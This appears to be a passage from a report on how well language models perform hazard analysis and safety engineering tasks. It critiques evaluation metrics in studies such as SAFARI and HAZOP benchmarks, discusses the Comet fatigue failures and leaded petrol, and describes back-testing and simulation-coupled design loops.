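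Human teams do not always apply STPA correctly either. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA project that had run for several years. Its engineers were highly experienced, but they had no formal training in the method and no experienced facilitator. The auditors scored the project from 0 to 3 on 70 items based on SAE's STPA standard. It scored 0 on 57 items, 1 on ten and 2 on one, and the other two did not apply. The team had used STPA's terms without carrying out most of its activities, much like ChatGPT in its early attempts. However, SAE published the standard only in March 2025, and the scores measure compliance with it, not the number of hazards missed.

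Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used systems thinking when working alone, and that both failed to build on their earlier answers.

Newer models may do better. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool around language models and then used it to analyse its own design. They checked whether the analysis arrived at the principles they had written for the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 principles for writing a sound analysis, and all 8 of those for matters such as logging and version control. A weaker pair of models recovered 12 of the first group and 3 of the second. The tool's software makes the models consider every type of unsafe action for every command, so the test doesn't show what they would list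 unaided. A principle counted as recovered if the text matched certain search patterns, so the scores show that the stronger pair raised more of the expected topics, but they don't show whether its analysis was correct.

### Tracing a hazard to the harm

In SAFARI, the models did badly at describing the chain of events from the malfunction to the hazardous event. Wu and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, grade each description from 1 to 5 against the engineers' text, then rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. The best of the nine models scored 0.200, which is an average grade of 1.8 if a grade of 1 became 0 and a grade of 5 became 1. The models described the physical consequences better. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 0.626.

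Wu and colleagues nevertheless say that the models generally perform well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.2. The grading may be part of the problem. The grader's marks correlated closely with those of certified engineers on 180 sample answers, but that means only that both ranked the answers in a similar order. If a grader always gave one mark less than the engineers, the two sets of marks would still correlate perfectly.

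According to Wu and colleagues, the models' main fault was to leave out context, such as a bend in the road, a slippery surface or poor visibility. The example they print is less convincing than it looks. A car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, about 33 m behind a car doing 20 km/h. In the engineers' description, the car behind is going downhill when it produces the unwanted force. The model's version has it accelerating on a straight road and hitting the car in front. Wu and colleagues fault the model for omitting context, but the scenario as printed does not mention a slope, so the model could only have guessed it. (The full records have a field for road layout, which may have included the slope.)

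The model made two mistakes. It left out the scenario's 33-metre gap between the cars, which affects how easily the driver can avoid a crash. The cars are closing at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, so at steady speeds the driver would have about six seconds before hitting the car in front. The model also invented the detail that the road is straight.

A grader that compares each answer with the engineers' text may mark a model down equally for the missing gap and the missing slope. The averages don't show how many of the lost marks came from details the model could have known. The score of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that models cannot follow a chain of causes, though it shows that their descriptions differ a good deal from the engineers'.

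### Resembling an expert's worksheet

A high similarity score can mislead too. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write worksheets for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's pipes, valves and sensors. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, and versions of Llama and Gemini. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

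A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert writes "pump stops, cooling flow lost, reactor overheats" and a model writes "pump stops, cooling flow lost, reactor cools". The Jaccard index, a common measure of similarity, divides the number of words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

6 / 8 = 75%

The two rows are 75% similar, although the model has the physics backwards. Lee and colleagues may have used a different measure, but any measure of similarity can overrate a wrong row because HAZOP worksheets share so much standard wording.

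Word overlap can also miss real agreement, because two engineers who described the same hazard in different words would appear to disagree. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses from different models, the share of matching items was 43 to 61 percentage points lower with a word-based measure than with one based on meaning.

Comparing a model's output with past accidents instead of an expert's worksheet creates another difficulty, because the model could score lower for describing an accident that nobody survived to report. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) measures the plausibility of generated accidents by their similarity to events in ASRS, a voluntary reporting system. According to the paper, these reports favour events that people noticed and survived, so catastrophes are under-represented.

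The low share of valid scenarios also adds to the engineer's workload. Gemini produced the most scenarios in Lee and colleagues' test, with 34.3 per worksheet. At the validity rates they report, about 7 to 13 of these would be valid, and an engineer would have to find and discard more than 20 others. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedural, such as training or inspections. Collier and colleagues describe the usual order of preference in product safety, which is to design the hazard out, then to add a protective device, and to rely on warnings and training only if neither is possible. A worksheet full of procedural safeguards leaves out the measures that engineers should consider first.

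### Rating the risk

SAFARI's main measure for ratings is macro-F1, which stops a model from scoring well by giving the commonest answer every time. For each class, such as ASIL B, precision is the share of the model's B ratings that are right, and recall is the share of true B cases that the model rates B. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

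Suppose that, of 100 hazards, 70 are rated QM (ordinary quality management), 15 A, 10 B and 5 C. A program that always prints "QM" has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7 ≈ 0.82 for QM but zero for the other three classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.82 / 4 ≈ 0.21.

The best ASIL score in SAFARI was 0.261, not far above that useless program's score. SAFARI's mix of classes differs from this example's, though QM is also very common in SAFARI. The following table gives macro-F1 for three of the ratings, first for direct answers and then for step-by-step reasoning.

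| Model | Severity | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.514 → 0.245 | 0.216 → 0.058 | 0.261 → 0.122 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.495 → 0.258 | 0.182 → 0.049 | 0.260 → 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.405 → 0.237 | 0.169 → 0.067 | 0.259 → 0.202 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.456 → 0.298 | 0.171 → 0.035 | 0.238 → 0.155 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.398 → 0.187 | 0.172 → 0.064 | 0.217 → 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.393 → 0.283 | 0.127 → 0.082 | 0.208 → 0.187 |
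| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.509 → 0.238 | 0.103 → 0.081 | 0.178 → 0.247 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.447 → 0.280 | 0.087 → 0.076 | 0.164 → 0.182 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.471 → 0.351 | 0.080 → 0.061 | 0.135 → 0.113 |

The scores may slightly understate how well the models did. No case in SAFARI has a true rating of ASIL D, but models sometimes predicted it. D would always score zero, so if the average includes it as a fifth class, the best score over the four classes that occur in the dataset would be 0.33, which is still poor.

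Step-by-step reasoning lowered every model's scores for severity and controllability. It also made the models much more likely to rate a hazard as QM, which means it needs no integrity level, when its true rating was ASIL A, B or C. They made this error in 14.9% of such cases when they answered directly and in 41.0% when they reasoned step by step. For ASIL C, the most serious of the three, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. This error can take a serious hazard out of the rest of the safety process.

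When DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned step by step instead of answering directly, its accuracy on ASILs rose from 38.7% to 44.6%, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202. A company that looked only at accuracy could miss that decline. A model that answers "QM" more often will tend to gain accuracy on a dataset in which QM is common. Step-by-step reasoning improved estimates of the fault tolerant time interval for eight of the nine models, so it may suit numerical estimates better than ratings.

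Wu and colleagues also compared the models with a few simple rules. The rules give a severity of S3 if the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise set severity by the difference in speed. Exposure depends on the type of road, and drops by one class in bad weather or poor visibility. Controllability is C2 if there is no driver or if the other road user is within a set safe distance, and C0 otherwise. They tested nine models with two styles of prompt, for a total of 18 configurations.

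| Rating | Best configuration | Simple rules | Configurations the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The rules rated severity better than every configuration that used step-by-step reasoning. Someone could write these rules in an afternoon, so a company should at least check that its model outperforms similar rules before considering the model's ratings. But the rules are not good enough to use either.

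It is unclear how well a human engineer would do on the same test. Two engineers reviewed each record and agreed about 90% of the time before a senior colleague settled their differences. However, they were checking ratings that a workshop had already produced, which is easier than rating a case from scratch. The European teams that assessed the ammonia plant started from scratch, and their estimates differed enormously. SAFARI also covers only one malfunction, so its scores may not apply to failed brakes or a stuck steering command.

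### A pedestrian 33 metres ahead

Wu and colleagues find that the models are weakest at rating controllability. In their printed example, a car slowing down at an urban junction produces unwanted drive force at 40 km/h while a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, is crossing the lane 33 m ahead. The engineers rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. The model agreed on exposure and severity but chose C3, which raised the sum to 10 and the result to ASIL D.

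A rough calculation supports the engineers. Assume, purely for illustration, that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². A speed of 40 km/h is 11.1 m/s, so the stopping distance is:

reaction: 11.1 × 1.5 ≈ 16.7 m

braking: 11.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 8.8 m

total: about 25.5 m

The car stops with 7.5 m to spare. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model focused on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the distance available to avoid it.

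But this calculation leaves out the malfunction. The unwanted force speeds the car up while the driver is reacting. The next table adds a steady acceleration during those 1.5 seconds and keeps the other assumptions, including full braking afterwards.

| Unwanted acceleration | Stopping distance | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 1 m/s² | 29.2 m | 3.8 m |
| 2 m/s² | 33.1 m | None |

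At 2 m/s², the car just reaches the pedestrian. A driver who was already braking would probably react in less than 1.5 seconds, which favours the engineers' rating, but a distracted driver might take longer. C1 is reasonable if the malfunction is mild or the driver is alert, and C3 only if the force is strong. The printed scenario doesn't give the strength of the force, so neither rating follows from it alone. The engineers may have had the figure from their project, but the model did not.

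Rating this case too high is a false alarm. It would not endanger the pedestrian, but it would commit the company to the most demanding development process when the engineers thought B was enough. If a model does this often, engineers will also stop taking its D ratings seriously.

### When the prompt contains the rules

Models rate hazards much better when they are given a rule to apply. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related controls of machines, defines required performance levels from a to e. The analyst starts at a and goes up two steps if the injury would be serious rather than slight, one step if exposure is frequent rather than rare, and one step if the harm would be hard to avoid.

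Researchers tested six models on sale in August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 machine hazards whose descriptions stated all three choices. With the standard's rules in the prompt, every model got about 99% or more of the levels right. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but left out the rules, accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini.

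These first 100 cases required only a lookup, which ordinary software can do without error. The researchers also used 100 descriptions in a safety engineer's own words, such as "hands inside a nip area during setup", and the model had to infer the three choices from each description. Without rules or guidance, several models got only about 55% to 60% right. For most models, including the rules again gave the best or nearly the best accuracy.

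Rules might not fix the ASIL ratings. SAFARI already does the final lookup in software, and the errors arise earlier, when a model judges controllability. The machine standard also has some clear thresholds. For example, exposure counts as frequent if the operator is in the danger area more often than once every 15 minutes. No such threshold settles whether a driver could stop for a particular pedestrian. Still, SAFARI's prompts contained only a short instruction on answer format and three solved examples. A company could add its own criteria for each rating, and the machinery results suggest that this is worth trying.

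Published figures for FMEA ratings are higher. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) had general-purpose models produce FMEA tables from diagrams of car systems. The models identified signals and classified components with 92% accuracy. Their scores for severity, occurrence and detection were 70% to 90% accurate, judged against answers validated by an experienced safety engineer. Badly drawn diagrams made the results markedly worse.

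An FMEA row, however, needs all three ratings. If each were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right in only about 51% of rows (0.8³). The figure would be 34% at 70% accuracy and 73% at 90%. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, also lists inconsistent ratings as a key limitation of language models.

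Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy found that the models could not reliably propose new ways to detect a failure. This weakness is more worrying than a rating one point too high. To invent a check, someone has to work out what a failure would change in the rest of the system before it hurts anyone, and whether a sensor or an inspection could detect that change.

### Omissions, false alarms and causal errors

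Changing the wording of a prompt can reduce false alarms but increase omissions. Qi and colleagues used several styles of prompt to ask ChatGPT for unsafe versions of 38 control actions in the electricity system. A prompt that spelled out the elements of STPA raised the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points compared with a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. But with the STPA prompt, ChatGPT correctly identified an average of 1.5 fewer unsafe actions per control action, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A team that measured only the share of correct answers would therefore choose the prompt that missed more unsafe actions.

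Adjusting a tool's prompts does not always remove every false alarm. The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes HAZOP.AI, whose results improved dramatically during a week of work on its prompts. It still occasionally listed failure modes that were not credible or drew conclusions that its information did not support. An engineer who knows the plant can delete such a row, but nothing in the table would alert them to a missing one. For the same reason, rating a serious hazard as QM is closer to an omission than to a false alarm, even though the hazard is listed.

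Only some of these errors are strong evidence about causal understanding. ChatGPT's satellite hazards violated a definition in the handbook, but a model could make that mistake and still know what happens when a satellite overheats. An invalid HAZOP scenario could get the physics wrong or refer to a valve that is not on the drawing, and the percentages from Lee and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of error.

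Controllability errors are better evidence, because the rating depends on what would happen at a different speed or distance. But disagreement with the engineers on a single case doesn't show whether the model would respond correctly to a change. Researchers could test this with SAFARI, whose records keep the malfunction constant and vary the circumstances. They could take a case and shorten only the gap to the pedestrian. A model with causal understanding should never rate the shorter gap as easier to control, even if both of its ratings differ from the engineers'. The same test would work for speed or fog. The simple rules would pass it for distance but would give the same controllability rating in thick fog as on a clear day.

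## Harms that appear after years of use or outside the product

Engineers can discover in an afternoon on a test track that a model misjudged whether a driver can stop for a pedestrian, but they may not find out for twenty years that it misjudged how long a wing will last. By then the company may have sold hundreds of aircraft, and airlines may be flying them in ways the designers never planned. Sometimes the people harmed never bought or used the product, so the specification given to the model does not mention them.

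Some harms develop slowly as materials fatigue, corrode and wear. The University of Illinois' *Fatigue Failure Examples* recounts how, in 1988, cracks around the rivets of an Aloha Airlines jet joined up and a section of the cabin blew off at 24,000 feet. Others arise when owners misuse a product or change how they use it, as when a truck built for paved roads is driven for years on gravel. Products can also cause harm by interacting with other systems. One electric-car charger is harmless, but a street full of them may overload the local transformer. Some products release dust, fumes or waste that reach people far away.

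Engineers can calculate or test some of the ways a product ages. The other harms depend on what people will do, what else they will build, and where a substance goes after it leaves the product.

### A fatigue calculation

Fatigue is the growth of tiny cracks under repeated loading until one of them breaks the part. Engineers first identified it in train axles in the early 1800s, according to Roper in the magazine Aerospace Testing International. For many metal parts, a power law gives a rough estimate of the life:

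N = C / Sᵐ

N is the number of load cycles before failure, and S is how far the stress rises and falls in each cycle. C and m are constants that engineers get by testing the material and the type of joint. Suppose the true stress is 20% above the estimate. C cancels out, and the fraction of the estimated life that remains is

1 / 1.2ᵐ

With m = 3, this is 1/1.728, or 58%, so a bracket that should have lasted 30 years would last about 17. With m = 5, it is 1/2.488, or 40%, and the bracket would last about 12 years. If the company had scheduled the first thorough inspection for year 15, the bracket with m = 5 would break before the inspection.

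| Stress above the estimate | Life remaining at m = 3 | Life remaining at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 62% |
| 20% | 58% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |

A change in use can have the same effect as a bad estimate. If stress is proportional to load, an owner who regularly carries 20% more than the designers assumed will also cut the life to 58% or 40%.

A language model can easily recite the power law. To apply it, the model would have to obtain or question several inputs:

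- the stress at the worst point of the part, which may be far above the average nearby
- the loads in actual service, and how often each one occurs
- C and m for this joint, with its real surface finish and exposure to corrosion
- how much the life varies between parts made to the same drawing
- whether the parts in any fatigue test had the same history as the parts customers will get

A design description rarely contains all of these. "Bracket cracks from fatigue" is a plausible row for almost any metal part that carries a varying load, and it would be the same for a bracket that lasts 12 years as for one that lasts 30. To assess the risk, a model would have to estimate the bracket's life, identify the inputs that affect it most, and give a different answer when the stress increases.

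### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952. In early 1954, two Comets broke up in flight over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, one aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the other 900. De Havilland had expected the cabin to last for 10,000 flights.

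The Comet's designers knew about fatigue. Builders of metal airliners in the 1930s had concentrated on static strength and given fatigue little or no thought (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2015). By about 1951, unexpected wing failures had convinced manufacturers that wings needed repeated-loading tests, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). But they still relied on a single large overload test for the cabin, because De Havilland, the British certification body and other experts believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue at its working pressure.

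This belief began to weaken in mid-1952, after the Comet had entered service. In 1953 de Havilland took a section of cabin from earlier tests and pressurised it another 16,000 times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. That still looked like an ample margin over 10,000 cycles.

The test was misleading because the same section had already withstood twice the working pressure. The FAA explains that this overload had permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft that carried passengers had never been overloaded in this way. When investigators put one of them in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly, the cabin failed after about 3,060 cycles, counting those from its earlier flights.

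De Havilland had also calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, less than half the strength of the metal. Investigators later used strain gauges on the aircraft in the tank and estimated 43,000 at the edge. The court's technical assessors warned against comparing the two figures directly, because de Havilland's was an average over two or three inches of skin. But cracks start where the stress is highest. If an engineer used 28,000 in the power law when the stress at the edge was 43,000, the true life would be 28% of the estimate at m = 3 and 12% at m = 5. De Havilland did not calculate the life this way because it relied on the tests.

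The belief that the stress was low also affected a decision in the factory. Workers found three small cracks in the reinforcing plates around windows on one of the two aircraft and drilled a hole at the end of each to stop it spreading. The court said this would have been appropriate if the stress had been as low as de Havilland believed, but it was high.

An engineer of the time could have inferred at least part of the danger. The court found that methods existed for calculating the stress distribution in a cabin, and that designers could benefit from using them more widely. De Havilland's chief structural engineer testified that he had known the overload might lengthen the life of the test section, but thought the margin was large enough to cover it. The court considered this reasonable and did not blame the company.

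The aviation literature of 1951 contained a good deal about fatigue in wings, and also the claim that the overload test made cabins safe. A model trained on it would probably have repeated that claim. To do better, it would have had to identify how the cabin that passed the tests differed from the cabins in service. In 1956 British regulators began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

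### Leaded petrol

Several scientists predicted the harm from leaded petrol before that harm was widespread. The additive, tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking, went on sale in February 1923. The seller suspended sales in May 1925 after workers who made and handled it had died. That month the US Surgeon General held a conference on the risk to the public and afterwards appointed a committee, which published its findings in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926).

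At the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson estimated how much lead a person would inhale in a busy street. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York traffic, at about 1 part in 10,000 of air. From data on exhaust gases, Henderson calculated that leaded petrol would give off about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. Someone who breathed 4,000 litres of street air in ten hours would therefore inhale

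4,000 × 1/10,000 × 1.4 ≈ 0.56 mg of lead

Henderson called this half a milligram. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. For the half-milligram figure, he assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, though he acknowledged that some would stick in the muffler.

Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that if all the petrol sold in the United States contained the additive, it would spread about 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but wanted proof that it was safe before sales resumed.

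Other speakers anticipated misuse and vague symptoms. David Edsall, also of Harvard, expected most people to ignore any warnings. Henderson had often seen boat owners clear a blocked petrol pipe by sucking on it. Edsall added that lead causes anaemia, digestive disease and general ill health in many more people than it visibly poisons, and that observers were likely to miss these cases.

Robert Kehoe, who had examined men exposed to leaded petrol, replied that industry should not discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions. But the men in his comparison group also had lead in their bodies, even though he had chosen them from a city where he believed nobody had sold leaded petrol. Edsall thought Kehoe's team had made a technical error or missed some earlier exposure. Another Yale scientist said that people in the city had used leaded petrol widely and the men had absorbed it. Once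 a pollutant reaches nearly everyone, researchers struggle to find an unexposed comparison group.

Howell and colleagues saw no good grounds for a ban, as long as regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. They admitted that they had studied few people for a short time, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They urged the government to continue the investigation as use spread.

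US regulators first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972, nearly 47 years after the conference. Even then, few published studies supported the limit, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Henderson had predicted in a 1925 speech, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

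*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, attributes heart disease in adults, lower intelligence in children and millions of premature deaths to lead in petrol. The scientists of 1925 correctly identified the source, the route into the body and the danger of accumulation. They could not establish how large the harm would be, and Edsall's list of likely symptoms included neither heart disease nor damage to children's intelligence.

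Scientists inferred the broad outline of the harm from published science. *Ethyl lead gas history* says the industry ignored the early warnings and funded scientists willing to support it. A language model in 1925 could have added little by listing lead poisoning as a hazard, because experts had already done so publicly. It might have helped by repeating Henderson's calculation for other cities and fuels, or by pointing out that the committee's short study could not detect a disease that took decades to develop.

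### What researchers have tested

No published test appears to have required a language model to predict which physical products would fail or be recalled after its training data ended. The closest work on undesirable consequences is about software. *BLIP* (2024) presents a tool for exploring such consequences in digital technologies. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) used models trained on news reports to suggest negative impacts of AI, and warns that people may think less critically if they treat the suggestions as complete. News reports are also a poor guide to harms that build up slowly, such as lead poisoning.

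Researchers have tested models on life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, collected 168 expert reviews of models' answers. The explanations were often reasonable, but some models invented up to 40% of their citations. A life-cycle assessment multiplies quantities such as kilograms of steel by published emission factors, so nobody can check the total if the source of a factor does not exist. It also covers only effects for which published factors already exist, so it would not reveal a new kind of harm.

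*RecallRisk-BERT* (2026) trained three models to classify US medical-device recalls by severity and reported cause. All three did worse when tested on later records than on a random sample. This may be because the random sample included records of recalls the models had seen in training, or because the mix of records changed over time. In either case, a company that tested on a random sample would overestimate how well the model would handle next year's recalls. But these models only classified recalls that had already happened. *RECALL-MM* (2025), a dataset of consumer product recalls, could supply cases for a test of prediction.

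### Why "predicting" a known accident proves little

A current model that reviews the Comet's design will very likely mention fatigue at the window corners, but it may only be repeating its training data, as with the Hyatt Regency walkways.

Researchers who study financial and political forecasting have the same problem when they back-test models by having them "forecast" events that have already happened. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the problem using two dates, the date of the imagined forecast and the model's training cutoff, when its training text ends. If the outcome became known between these dates, the model may recall it instead of predicting it, and the test will understate the model's error.

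Instructions do not reliably prevent this. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work in which models recalled economic figures even after researchers told them to respect an earlier cutoff date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models cannot reliably judge whether something they know dates from before the cutoff. Its method splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one, and has the model try again if any claim is too recent. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains a model to choose only evidence from before a given date.

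These methods may suit financial forecasts better than hazard analysis. A model trained on accounts of the Comet crashes could support a warning about the aircraft's windows with a 1940s textbook, and every claim would pass the date check. But it would have used hindsight to pick the right hazard out of hundreds of possible ones.

The people who write a test can also give away the answer through their choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that researchers choose back-test questions after they know what happened. For example, they are unlikely to ask about a company's 2025 results if it shut down in 2024, so the question itself suggests that the company survived. Similarly, a question about the windows of an old aircraft suggests that the windows were a problem.

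### Designing a fair back-test

Researchers could test a model on products released after its training cutoff. They would save the documents available at launch, have the model predict what would fail and under what conditions, and then wait to see what failed. They would have to follow every product in a category, because if they included only products that later failed, the model could infer that there was a failure to find.

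Testing whether a model can anticipate these harms would take many products and a long time. If 1% of designs had a serious failure within three years, researchers would need to follow 3,000 designs to expect 30 failures. Even if the model had predicted all 30, researchers could only conclude, by the rule of three, that its miss rate was below about 10%. Three years is also too short for most fatigue failures to appear, and far too short for a harm like that of leaded petrol. The model would be obsolete by the time a 20-year test ended.

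Another approach is to train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Reading or Remembering?* describes DatedGPT, a set of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, so a larger model might find a hazard that one of these missed. The surviving text from an earlier period is also incomplete. A model trained on everything published by 1951 would probably not have seen de Havilland's internal calculations.

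Testing models on disguised and altered versions of past cases is quicker. Researchers could turn the Comet's cabin into a pressurised capsule with rectangular hatches, new dimensions and a different alloy, and write two versions of the case. In the first, the test capsule has survived a large overload before its fatigue test, and in the second it is new. Only the first version gives reason to distrust the fatigue result, so a model that repeats the Comet's lesson in both will get one wrong. A similar pair based on leaded petrol could compare an additive that builds up in bone with one that leaves the body within hours.

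Such cases have weaknesses too. The researchers have to mention the earlier overload, which signals that it may matter, but a real design file might leave it out. Each altered case also needs a solver or a physical test to establish the right answer. Disguising a case can also change a model's score for reasons other than memory. *Reading or Remembering?* cites a study in which removing company names from headlines improved a model's trading results even for a period covered by its training, apparently because the names had distracted it.

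Researchers can check separately whether a model is recalling outcomes. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often various AI agents would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.1's estimates were off by 4.5 percentage points when it had information about other agents, and by 18.9 points when it had to answer from memory. For agents whose results came out after its training cutoff, its error was 5.3 points. Both findings suggest that it was not just recalling results, although the second covers only 11 agents. For engineering cases, researchers could give the model only a product's name and year, and discard the case if the model names the failure. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks the model whether it remembers an event and requires specific details as evidence, but this catches only the memories that the model reports.

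A back-test also needs products that turned out to be safe, or a model could score perfectly by predicting disaster every time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a useful source of cases because experts identified when the first warnings about each hazard appeared. But most of its cases are harms that people warned about and nobody prevented. A later volume from the agency also examines false alarms, where governments regulated as a precaution and later found it was unnecessary. A fair test would include some of these, along with ordinary products that aged without trouble.

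## Coupling the model to simulation and formal checks

A back-test takes years and measures a language model's record on other products. A company could instead check each answer as it arrives. On this third view of the dispute, the language model only makes suggestions, and software built on physics or logic determines which to accept.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) named this arrangement LLM-Modulo and gave it a general form. They study planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. They argue that language models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but are useful as a source of approximate knowledge. In LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes a plan, external "critics" test it, and the model uses their feedback to try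 again. A critic is sound if it never accepts a wrong plan. If all the critics are sound, every plan the system outputs is correct, even if most proposals were bad.

A safety engineer could then use a language model that got only one design in ten right, since the critics would reject the wrong designs and the model would need about ten attempts on average to produce a right one. The company would not have to collect 30,000 clean test cases or determine whether the model understands anything.

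Part of the original argument is out of date. Kambhampati and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. It did worse when it checked and revised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones. Judging by Yang and Wang's tests, newer language models check work much better. Outside checks are still worth using, because a solver normally gives the same answer to the same input, whereas a language model's answers can change between runs, as Opus 5's did.

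A more serious difficulty is that omissions are harder to notice in hazard analysis than in planning. Kambhampati and colleagues say that the completeness of their loop depends on the language model's ability to generate all the relevant candidates. Users of a planning system notice when it never generates a good plan, because they get no plan. But if the model leaves out a hazard, the critics have nothing to reject, and the loop finishes normally.

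### The loop for a motor bracket

Suppose a company needs a steel bracket to hold an electric motor. The loop would work as follows.

1. Requirements: an engineer states that the bracket must carry the motor, that the stress must stay below 50% of yield (the stress at which the steel bends permanently), and that the bracket should be as light as possible.
2. Proposal: the language model suggests a shape and a thickness. It also lists load cases, the situations the bracket has to withstand, such as the motor's weight or a person leaning on it.
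3. Solver run: a finite-element program divides the bracket into thousands of small pieces and computes the stress in each piece for every load case.
4. Comparison: ordinary software compares the highest stress with the limit.
5. Revision: the language model receives the results and changes the design.
6. Record: software stores the inputs, the results and the version of every program, so that an engineer can repeat the run.

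The solver handles the arithmetic, but the first two steps determine what it calculates. *VEHBench* (Su, Luo and Hu, 2026) tested how language models handle design briefs for small devices that turn vibration into electricity to power sensors. Some of the briefs lacked necessary information and others required something physically impossible. The 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could propose a design, ask for information or declare the brief infeasible.

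When the language models should have asked or declined, they began designing 68% of the time on average. Needless questions and refusals were rare, at under 9%. An explicit option to report a flaw had helped on Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, but most of these models had such options and rarely used them. An engineer should therefore check the requirements before the loop starts. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a tool in which the language model drafts a description of the system's requirements and the engineer corrects it before the tool generates any hazards. Fraunhofer IKS gives no figures for how many hazards the tool finds or misses.

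Language models also struggle to revise a failed design. Su and colleagues gave them design histories that had gone wrong, and on average the models recovered a workable design in only 32% of cases. On a sample of 36 tasks, recovery rose from 50% to 63% when the full history was replaced with a short summary from the checking software, which listed the current design, the best workable design so far and the limits still broken. The full history may therefore be the wrong input for the model, though it is useful to an engineer who investigates a failure later.

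### How designs perform in simulation

In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 101 design tasks in nine fields, from robot controllers to load-bearing structures, and judged the designs with simulations and other automated checks. The best model, o3, passed 34% of the time. All 12 failed every attempt at the analog chip designs.

Guo and colleagues then let four of the language models see their results and revise their designs. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60% after ten rounds, though the language models still failed the analog chip tasks. Some of the gain may have come from having ten attempts rather than from the feedback. The same scripts provided the feedback and graded the final design, so a language model could also improve by learning what the scripts measured.

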